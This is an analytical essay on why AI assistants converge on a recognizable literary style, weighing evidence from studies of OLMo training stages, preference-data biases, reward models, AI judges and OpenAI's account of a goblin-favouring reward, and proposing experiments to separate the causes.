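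Alexander is also guessing about the raters. He says only that both models were "likely" trained through RLHF, and he cites no rater votes. The evidence that lay readers enjoy such effects is weak. Juzek and Ward's participants preferred AI-associated words by a margin that may have been due to chance, and the business students in Marco and colleagues' study liked long, elaborate sentences in film synopses, which contain few metaphors. A better test would show annotators and experienced readers the same story with and without its similes. If annotators consistently chose the ornate version and experienced readers the plain one, Alexander would be right about both groups.

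Overwrought prose can still be generic. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, scores the two faults separately. A passage loses points as generic if it could fit any story, and as overwrought if it strains for effect or piles up figures of speech. A paragraph about shadows, echoes and heartbeats could lose points for both. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern Branwen blames RLHF for making chatbots boring, but he also finds their punchy lines and constant contrasts exhausting. Much of the disagreement over whether AI prose is bland or overwrought may arise because some critics are judging its content and others its straining for effect.

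### Dislike and fatigue

A compromise style should also put off few readers. In the datasets that Marco and colleagues studied, critics and writers almost always preferred *New Yorker* stories to AI ones, while business students slightly favoured AI synopses over ordinary ones. But these preferences don't show whether readers disliked the text they ranked lower.

Experts don't seem to reject everything a model writes. In one comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three readers with graduate training in creative writing judged two imitations of the novelist Junot Díaz, one by a writer with similar training and one by a fine-tuned model. All three found the model's version closer to Díaz's style. One example proves little about quality, but it suggests that experts may object to assistants' default style and could accept other prose written by models.

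Readers may also object to how often they meet that style. A commenter on Interconnects argues that if someone cloned the best human writer a billion times, everyone would soon tire of that writer's quirks. The commenter loved Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for a week, until "imagine a football field" became tiresome. On this view, developers can't solve the problem by choosing a better voice, because any distinctive voice becomes annoying once people recognize it, and the alternative is a bland one.

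The repetition explanation requires premise 3, that training concentrates output on one style, but not premise 4, that the style is a compromise. Elias the lighthouse keeper and Elara Voss are tiresome only because they appear so often. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* similarly defines a cliché as a phrase that has lost its impact through overuse, so the same sentence could be fresh in 2021 and a cliché in 2026, depending on what else people have read.

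The Kenyan writer, for example, learned his formal style at school and complains that readers now tell him he sounds like ChatGPT. If readers who would once have admired his prose now dislike it, their taste must have changed. But his essay is about readers suspecting that AI wrote his work, and they can suspect that without being tired of the style.

An experiment could separate dislike from fatigue by controlling how much people read. Researchers would recruit readers with little experience of AI fiction and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would read 20 stories by one AI assistant, the second would read 20 by one skilled human author with a strong voice, and the third would read 20 by 20 different people. Participants would rate each story they read, and the order would vary so that every story came first for some readers and last for others.

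If readers dislike the AI style itself, they should rate the assistant's stories low from the start. If they merely tire of it, their ratings should start high and then fall, and the human author's ratings should fall in much the same way. Alexander's theory predicts that both sets of ratings will start high but the assistant's will fall faster, because readers tire of conspicuous tricks sooner than subtle ones. The group with 20 different authors would show how much of any decline comes from reading 20 stories in a row.

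Such an experiment would also help developers decide what to change. If readers disliked the assistant's style at first sight, a better way of combining annotators' judgments might find one they like. If they liked the style in the first story but were tired of it by the tenth, the assistant would need to vary its style, even if the developer had chosen it well. However, readers with little experience of AI prose are becoming hard to find, and those who remain may also have different tastes from other readers.

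## The training stage at which the style appears

If combining people's preferences creates the AI style, a model should write much less like a typical assistant before it trains on preference pairs than afterwards. This can be tested on an open model such as OLMo, whose developers release the base model and a copy after each later stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). Only DPO uses preference pairs, so the argument predicts that the style will change most at that stage.

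### Four versions of a model finish the same stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, made this comparison for fiction. They collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written in workshops in response to prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of OLMo 32B write five endings from each point. They then compared these with the original endings.

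To measure style, they used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers meant to reflect its style and ignore its content. Averaging these lists gives each ending a position, and the spread of positions across stories is the style variance. A separate classifier assigned an emotion to each sentence, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

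| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

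The last row is high when a story lingers on a subject and then jumps, and low when it moves in equal steps.

Different features change at different stages. Conflict drops to about half the human level at SFT, before any training on preference pairs, and DPO lowers it by only another two percentage points. Most of the surprise and curiosity remains after SFT, but both then fall by nearly half at DPO. Sadness and loss account for 9% of sentences both in the human endings and after SFT, and rise to 11% after DPO. Mak and colleagues found that readers disagree about sadness in stories, so training that suppresses whatever divides readers should have reduced it.

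The classifier matched its reference labels on only about two-thirds of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that such errors affect human and AI text alike, and so make the differences look smaller than they are.

The largest change in the table, the fall in style variance from 6.03 to 0.84, is also the least reliable. The base model's endings averaged 12 sentences and the human ones 56, and an average over few sentences varies more by chance. When Li and colleagues based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance was only 2.50. The base model also received only the story so far, while the later versions were told to continue it in the same tone, style and voice. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction as plain text. The table for this test shows style variance relative to human endings, recalculated on matched stories.

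| Version | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, story only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone made the base model's endings less varied than the human ones, but it had little effect on the other two sets. The instruction also explains little of the loss of emotion. In the *New Yorker* endings, it lowered the base model's combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79% to 69%, whereas the share after SFT was 37%.

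The effect of DPO also depends on the stories. On StoryStar, SFT increased the variance and DPO then cut it by almost four-fifths, as the argument predicts, although that set has only 100 stories. On the workshop stories, SFT had a larger effect than DPO.

Li and colleagues also compared the five endings that each version wrote for the same *New Yorker* opening. The variance in style was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The SFT and DPO versions received the same instruction and wrote endings of comparable length, so most of the drop between them probably comes from training. This is the study's clearest evidence that preference training narrows style.

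### Ordinary fiction as the destination

Conflict, surprise and curiosity made up 41% of sentences in the human endings from *The New Yorker*, 26% in those from the workshop stories and 23% in those from StoryStar. After RLVR, the model's figures were 21%, 20% and 17%. Its style became almost the same for all three sets, even though it was instructed to match each story's voice.

The final version's style was far from that of the *New Yorker* authors, at a distance of 0.52, but only 0.02 from that of each group of amateurs. For the workshop stories, training brought the model closer to the human authors, reducing the distance from 0.09 in the base model to 0.02. Li and colleagues consider whether training might act like a good editor who removes excess, but reject the idea because training moves the model away from the one set of stories that professional editors had worked on.

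The model's shift toward ordinary fiction fits a majority style at least as well as it fits a compromise between tastes. If most people like the kind of story that amateurs write, a model that learns from their votes should write that way too. However, Li and colleagues did not ask readers to rank the endings, and they do not claim to know why the model shifted. Annotators may reward conventional endings, or the practical prose in SFT examples may influence how the model writes stories.

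Three other model families show a similar pattern. Assistant versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 wrote with less conflict, surprise and curiosity than their base models and moved between topics more evenly. Their style narrowed less consistently. These comparisons leave out the intermediate training stages, so they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO.

### What AI detectors recognize

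A model can lose variety without sounding like an AI assistant, so the recognizable style has to be tested separately. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their assistant versions continue the openings of five kinds of human text, including news articles, college essays and fiction. They kept only continuations of about the same length as the original, and screened the base models' output for text that had broken down.

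Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the assistant versions' texts as AI writing, but 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The base models' texts also shared longer runs of words with a large collection of human writing from before 2023 than the assistants' texts did. One assistant's story begins with a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds" and a wind that "whispered its secrets".

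Not all machine-written text, therefore, has the recognizable style. But the low detection rates for base models don't prove that they write like people, because detectors presumably learn mainly from assistants' text, which is most of the AI text people encounter.

The prompts differed here too. Base models received plain text to continue, while assistant versions received the text in their usual chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three assistant versions the same plain text as their base models, the detection rates still differed by 51, 31 and 90 percentage points, so the format explains only part of the gap.

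These figures combine the effects of all the later stages. Anand and colleagues compared individual stages by measuring a pattern in the models' internal activity that accounts for some of what detectors pick up. In the OLMo and Tulu families, this pattern was generally strongest after SFT, though in OLMo's scientific abstracts it was stronger after DPO. This suggests that the style starts early, but it doesn't show what share of texts detectors would flag after each stage.

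### How much variety each stage removes

Other studies measure how much a model's answers to the same request differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

They followed three lines of training from one base model. The Think model writes out its reasoning before answering, and its SFT examples came from just two other AI models. The Instruct model answers directly, and its examples came from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

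*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures variety in the answers of the older OLMo 2 7B. A separate base model reads nine answers to a request, and the score is how poorly it predicts the tenth, corrected so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. The table puts these results beside the *New Yorker* endings and shows how much of the original base model's variety remains after each stage, though the rows use different scales.

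| Model | What varies | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Meaning | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Meaning | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Meaning | – | – | 93% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Predictability | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 32B | Style of endings to one story | 83% | 37% | 43% |

Of the rows with separate stages, all but the last show the largest drop at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Instruct model as collapsing at DPO. DPO does remove much more variety from Instruct than from the Think model, but on average Instruct loses even more at SFT. They conclude that the timing depends on the training data, because Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of stages with different examples.

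The Instruct model complicates this conclusion. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and raised that to 62%. Imitating a broad set of examples can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Instruct then entered DPO with more variety to lose than Think did.

The last row may differ from the others because the topics and ideas in a model's answers narrow at SFT, while their style narrows at DPO. The first three rows measure meaning, while the fourth measures any repetition that helps predict the next answer, including repeated style. But the rows also differ in tasks and models, so researchers would need to apply the different measures to the same answers to test this explanation.

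Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found an effect early in training. They sent each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. After SFT, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only slightly. Those small increases are better evidence of an early effect than the 0.7 itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers after SFT as after DPO and RLVR.

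A model's writing can also improve as it loses variety. The Think and Instruct models retained only about 37% of the base model's variety in stories, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. These results give developers a reason to accept the loss, though human readers might judge the stories differently.

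### Where the training examples come from

A large change at SFT doesn't necessarily count against the argument, even though no one's preferences are aggregated at that stage, because SFT examples often come from assistants that have already been through preference training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Instruct model's sources included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the Think model's were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that imitates their answers may pick up a style that came from their preference training.

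In the restaurant example, comparing stages can then be misleading. Suppose one company trains an assistant on the 60–40 vote for the chopsticks paragraph at β = 0.1, so that, as before, it writes that version 98% of the time. Another developer uses thousands of the assistant's restaurant scenes as SFT examples for a model that started out writing both versions equally often. If the model imitates them accurately, it also writes the chopsticks version 98% of the time. DPO on the same 60–40 vote then raises the share to 99.97%. SFT appears to have caused almost the entire change, although all of it comes from annotators' votes.

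If DPO narrows OLMo's prose, that would show that preference training can narrow prose, but the cause need not be divided human taste. Many of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 7B come from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. The Instruct model's data also include pairs that a GPT model judged. Both kinds of pairs can teach a model to prefer one style, but they don't record disagreements between human readers.

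Inheritance from other assistants can't explain all the sameness, because some of it is already present in base models. Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete metaphors about time. With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. With the same opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Habits this strong need little or no reinforcement from annotators to persist.

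Fortier and colleagues then tested whether SFT creates such habits or only reveals them. They trained the Llama base model on 30 metaphors that showed the desired format and 950 examples from LIMA, a small dataset whose answers come mostly from people. None of the 30 metaphors used the five topics they planned to test or the images that models usually use for those topics. The trained model still used one image clearly more often than any other for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Its metaphors for hope, the fifth topic, were more varied.

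In further runs, one metaphor for each topic was added to the training data. When it used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used an unlikely food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still most often compared time to a river. It adopted the sandwich only after training on five to seven copies of that metaphor. SFT on a small dataset therefore strengthens an existing habit far more easily than it creates a new one.

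Assistants could have had some influence even here, since Claude wrote the 30 metaphors and Llama 3.1's pretraining text may contain assistants' answers. The river is an old comparison, so neither is needed to explain it. But a preference for familiar images in one-sentence metaphors is only a small part of a house style, and it doesn't explain why OLMo's stories lost so much of their conflict at SFT. A narrow set of training examples could cause such a change, whether people or models wrote them.

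### An experiment that could settle the question

Both Li and colleagues and Anand and colleagues say that researchers would have to vary the ingredients of training separately to find the cause. A test of the argument about divided tastes would best start with a base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT and so contains almost no assistant prose. People with different styles would then write the SFT examples, supervised to make sure they didn't use AI. Fortier and colleagues trained a usable model on fewer than 1,000 examples, so this stage could be affordable.

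Next, annotators would compare answers in several distinctive voices and a plain one. Each annotator would judge many pairs, some of them twice, so that researchers could separate stable tastes from careless votes and identify taste groups. The researchers would then train copies of the same SFT model on the same pairs, changing only whose votes they used or how they combined them. The competing explanations predict different results:

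| Votes used in training | If combining divided tastes causes the AI style | If annotators share a taste for it | If it comes from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Varied voices | Varied voices | AI style |
| One taste group's | That group's favourite voice | AI style | AI style |
| All groups' together | AI style | AI style | AI style |

The second row distinguishes between the first two explanations. If a copy of the model trained only on the votes of people who love lyrical prose still writes like ChatGPT, disagreement with other groups can't be the reason for that style.

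Each copy would need the same number of votes, the same β and the same amount of training. Variety would probably fall in every copy trained on votes, even if the votes came from a single group, so the researchers should compare the style of each copy's answers as well as their variety. Readers from every taste group would also have to rank the results to show whether the combined style is a compromise.

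Further copies could use different ways of combining everyone's judgments. Majority labels and individual votes might lead to the same style, so ratings offer a better contrast. In the earlier example with five equal taste groups, the plain voice could win every vote and still lose on ratings. If the copy trained on votes wrote plainly and the copy trained on ratings wrote in a distinctive voice, the method of combining judgments would have to explain the difference, because both copies would share the same readers, pairs and starting model.

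Fortier and colleagues' LIMA experiment comes close to the first row, since it used mostly human examples and no preference training. They found repeated images but did not examine whether the model's longer texts read like typical AI prose. Researchers could start by having the model write essays and stories, and asking readers to compare them with a current assistant's.

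## Causes that do not depend on divided taste

Training amplifies whatever the scores favour, so an assistant could develop a recognizable style even if its readers agreed about everything. All the annotators may share a bias, for example, or the judge may be an AI model with unusual biases.

### A shared liking for familiar text

People tend to like what they have met before and what they can read without effort. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators therefore favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. They measure how conventional an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, because a base model has learned what text usually looks like. In their model, an answer's score has two parts:

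score(y) = true quality of y + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias and π_ref(y) is the base model's probability of writing y. Putting this score into the formula for the ideal trained assistant, with the base model as the starting version, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality of y / β)

If two answers are equally good, only the exponent 1 + α/β changes their relative probability. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

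An answer only has to be more common than each alternative to benefit. If a base model named 3% of its heroines Elara and gave no other name to more than 2%, Elara would become more common relative to every other name. The theory is less convincing as an explanation of overwrought prose, since few writers would predictably describe a lamp as "a violet bruise of light".

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their idea on HelpSteer, HelpSteer2's predecessor, which has separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, they checked whether the more predictable answer was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. By these estimates, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other is preferred about 59% of the time. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one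 in 54% to 62% of pairs, though one of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. A base model gives low probability to clumsy sentences, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 makes the exponent 6.7. A model that gave one of two equally good answers 60% of the time before training would then give it 94% of the time after. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the average corresponds to only 0.0057 on the total, so at the same β the 60% would rise only to 61%. For a 20-token joke at β = 0.01, it would rise to 83%. On this calculation, the measured bias explains repeated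 jokes better than sameness in long stories.

If every annotator has this bias toward familiar answers, no method of combining their votes will remove it. Suppose each annotator chooses the more familiar answer 59% of the time. Training on every vote keeps the 59%, majority labels from panels of five raise it to about 67%, and a separate reward model for each taste group learns the same bias. But the published estimates pool all the annotators, so they can't show whether everyone shares the bias or only some do. Estimating α separately for each annotator would show whether nearly everyone has it.

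### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also offer a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about cars and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In their example, a model asked five separate times for one joke told the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tire from running over a fork in the road. When asked for five jokes with probabilities, it told five different ones.

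One method for increasing diversity is to ask the model for a distribution of responses instead of a single response. The rationale is that a model which always gives its most typical response will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but will answer a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set, which can resemble what the base model would have produced. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

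The method may work without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking only for a list of answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87.2% with them. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them.

The prompt's success is weak evidence for the familiarity theory, whichever part of the prompt is responsible. It shows that the variety can still be recovered after training, but not why the model had stopped producing it.

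The remedy also does little to change the house style. In one test, the stories had to begin "Are there children?" Ordinary requests produced characters named Elara, Mara and Elias. The new prompt produced more varied plots, including one in which an AI asks the question, but the stories still included characters named Kaelen and Lyra and the sentence "A cold dread seeped into Evelyn's bones."

### Narrow examples and narrow choices

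A model may learn much of its style from a narrow set of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, before anyone votes on its answers. The large changes in OLMo during SFT suggest this.

Imitation doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the ones it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning can also bring variety closer to the target, by raising it when it is too low or lowering it when it is too high.

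Narrow data can also limit what annotators can express. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets. In PRISM, the answers come from 21 models and differ in style, tone and whether the model responds or refuses. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values, and these answers differ in topic but are fairly consistent in style. An annotator who dislikes that style can't vote against it because every candidate has it, so no voting rule can recover that opinion from the votes.

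A developer could test this explanation by replacing the SFT examples with varied human writing and leaving the preference data unchanged. If most of the house style disappeared, the annotators' votes in that data could not have been its main source.

### Taste that reward models fail to learn

Training can find a compromise between tastes only if the reward model has learned those tastes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source group M-A-P, suggests that many reward models barely learn them. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including poems, eulogies and advertisements. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious errors.

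Annotators with eight hours of training then scored each text from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and publishable). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score without explaining it, scored the annotators' choice higher in 52.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore missed even preferences that most of the annotators shared.

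That average has problems. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics. Its English results match another model's in seven of the eight genres, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out both sets raises the average only to 54.7%, but one standard model reached 62.6% in English. The rule for agreement was also weak, because whenever three annotators each pick a winner, at least two will agree.

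Still, the pairs do contain a preference that a model can detect. The researchers also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose, and one of these agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the whole class, but the three models averaged about 65% across both languages.)

A standard reward model that scores close to 50% may have learned no literary taste, or one different from the annotators'. The annotators followed a rubric that rewarded originality, and less practised readers might have preferred the predictable text. Either way, training would amplify gaps between the model's scores that don't reflect these annotators' preferences. An assistant could end up with a strong style that no group of readers had chosen.

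Researchers could separate this from the effect of pooling by training a standard reward model on votes from one taste group, then testing it on new pairs judged by the same people. Pooling would be the problem if the model did well on those pairs but badly after training on everyone's votes. If it did badly both times, it would be failing to learn taste at all.

### Hurried annotators and competing goals

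Good prose can take longer to read. Lambert points out in Interconnects that companies often pay by the item for training data, which gives the people who create it a reason to move on quickly from a rich or complex answer. He adds that training exploits signals easier to detect than good writing, such as length and flattery.

Movva and colleagues measured some preferences of this kind by estimating how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

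| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answers | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The first four results could explain much of the familiar assistant style even if training involved no compromise between tastes. LMArena is a website where people compare models' answers. If most of its visitors like headings and lists, training on their votes will produce headings and lists. Reddit's users reward a quite different style, so a developer's choice of annotators may matter more than how it combines their votes.

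However, these are average effects. Movva and colleagues predicted votes in Community Alignment better when they gave each annotator separate weights, so people within one dataset also differ. Their analysis controlled for length, which was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

The effect of haste would be easy to test by having annotators judge similar pairs under hourly and per-item pay. If they chose simpler prose only when paid per item, the payment scheme would be creating that preference.

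Style also competes with other goals. Lambert notes that training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other qualities, which makes it harder for any one to stand out. Suppose annotators prefer the chopsticks paragraph to the plain one by 60 to 40 on style, but prefer the plain one by 60 to 40 on clarity. If clarity counts nine times as much as style in the total score, an assistant that starts out equally likely to write either version will write the plain one about 96% of the time at β = 0.1. Raising the style vote to 80 to 20 would lower that only to about 91%.

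The assistant in this example writes plainly because the developer values clarity, whether or not readers are divided about style. If giving style more weight changed the prose while the votes and the method of combining them stayed the same, the balance between goals would be responsible for the plainness.

### AI judges and literary nonsense

An AI model can compare the answers without any human readers. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, studied which writing such models rate highly, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the results for literary quality.

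The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated text included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Training on such ratings would push an assistant toward overwrought prose.

Heilig's study had not yet gone through peer review. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in it, said it wasn't clear to him that people are very different from the models. If human annotators rated the same sentences as highly as the models did, replacing AI judges with people would not help.

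Other tests show that AI judges often disagree with trained annotators. On WritingPreferenceBench, 14 judges agreed with the annotators on an average of 53.9% of pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 526 of those pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, 63.9%. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57.2% but hardly changed that of the other two.

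A judge that scores near 50% may have a strong, consistent preference for something that has little to do with the annotators' choices, rather than choosing at random. The English playscript results in *Beyond Correctness* hint at this. Of the 14 judges, 13 scored below 50%, meaning that they mostly preferred the scripts the annotators had rejected, and three scored only 17.4%. However, the percentages imply only about 23 pairs, so the result needs repeating.

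AI judges may not apply stable standards either. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), evaluators judged the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on whether it was labeled as human or AI writing. The effect was stronger in AI judges than in people.

Human votes may still have some influence, because an AI judge has usually had preference training itself. To measure the judge's own effect, a developer could have people and an AI model label the same pairs of responses, then train one copy of an assistant on each set of labels. If only the copy trained on AI labels began to write ornate prose, that would suggest the judge's preferences were the cause.

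### A reward for goblins

Developers also shape an assistant's style directly, sometimes with unexpected results. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI eventually traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

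During reinforcement learning, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without those words. The habit then spread to responses written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the words increased by nearly the same proportion as in responses written with them.

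OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. A reward makes a word more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as SFT examples, and the next version becomes even more likely to use the word. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused.

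OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

This is a company's account of its own product, but it is unusually specific. It traces one verbal habit from a single reward to the assistant's general style, and the habit is too odd to be a compromise between readers. We can't assume that every recurring word has a similar history, but OpenAI could look for others that do by comparing each reward's scores for answers with and without the suspected word, as it did for goblins.

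Other choices are commercial. Lambert argues that no company will give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which by his account wrote a little better than its contemporaries but was withdrawn soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. He adds that a literary masterpiece would be worse for most of the tasks he gives an AI. A developer with these priorities might choose plain, quick prose even if it knew what every reader enjoyed.

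### Side effects of the training method

Some loss of diversity may occur even if nobody's judgment is biased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it follows from maximizing the average reward. If several answers earn the same reward, using all of them earns no more than using one. An answer the assistant happens to give more often also receives more reinforcement, which can make it even more common. In the ideal solution described earlier, the KL penalty would preserve the starting odds between equally rewarded answers, but the paper argues that collapse persists in practice even when developers tune training carefully.

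*ECHO* (2026) identifies another side effect, this one in training on preference pairs. Methods such as DPO depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which barely changes when the same word becomes more likely in both. If this shared increase grows large enough, the word can displace those the base model would have used. The paper reports this effect across 17 lines of base models and finds that penalizing the shared increase helps to prevent it.

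A model can go wrong in this way while still appearing to learn people's preferences. Across the training runs in *ECHO*, models that were better at ranking new pairs tended to produce answers that an outside judge rated lower (correlation −0.78). This failure is more drastic than an ordinary house style, and it is unknown whether a mild form contributes to overused words.

Random labels would help to isolate both effects. If a developer chose the winner of each pair by coin toss and the assistant's vocabulary still narrowed, readers' tastes could not explain the change.

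### What a different voting rule could change

A developer can change how it combines votes, for example by replacing majority labels with ratings or by scoring each taste group separately. The table shows which causes such a change could address.

| Cause | Could combining votes differently help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Divided tastes with a shared second choice | Yes | Another rule can give more weight to favourites or to strong preferences |
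| Liking for familiar text | Only if annotators differ in it | A bias that everyone shares survives every rule |
| Narrow examples or candidates | No | Annotators can't choose a style that they never see |
| Reward model doesn't learn taste | Probably not | The scores don't follow the votes closely under any rule |
| Hurried annotators | Partly | Careful annotators can count for more, unless the pay makes everyone hurry |
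| Other goals outweigh style | No | The developer has to change the balance between goals |
| A single AI judge | No | There is only one opinion |
| Rewards for a personality | No | The developer has to change or remove the reward |
| Side effects of training | No | They can occur even without any bias in the votes |

These causes can also work together. In the earlier example with five taste groups, the plain voice wins because everyone ranks it second, perhaps because it is familiar. The shared bias toward familiar prose would then explain the ranking, and the method of counting votes would explain how a second choice beats each group's favourite. A developer could get a different style by giving first choices more weight, even if every reader kept the same bias.

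## Sharing one model's output among several tastes

An assistant asked to write a restaurant scene usually has no information about the reader's taste. It can still vary its voice from one answer to the next, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so. The population of five equal taste groups is a useful test of these rules because standard training almost always gives those readers the plain voice, which is everyone's second choice.

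### Scores that record disagreement

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The first version predicts a mean and a variance, so that different annotators' scores form a bell curve. The difference between two answers' scores forms another bell curve. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, half a point to one and a half points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training moves the predicted shares of these labels toward the annotators' votes.

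Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of annotators significantly preferring one answer and another 23% significantly preferring the other. A Bradley-Terry model would predict an even split in both cases.

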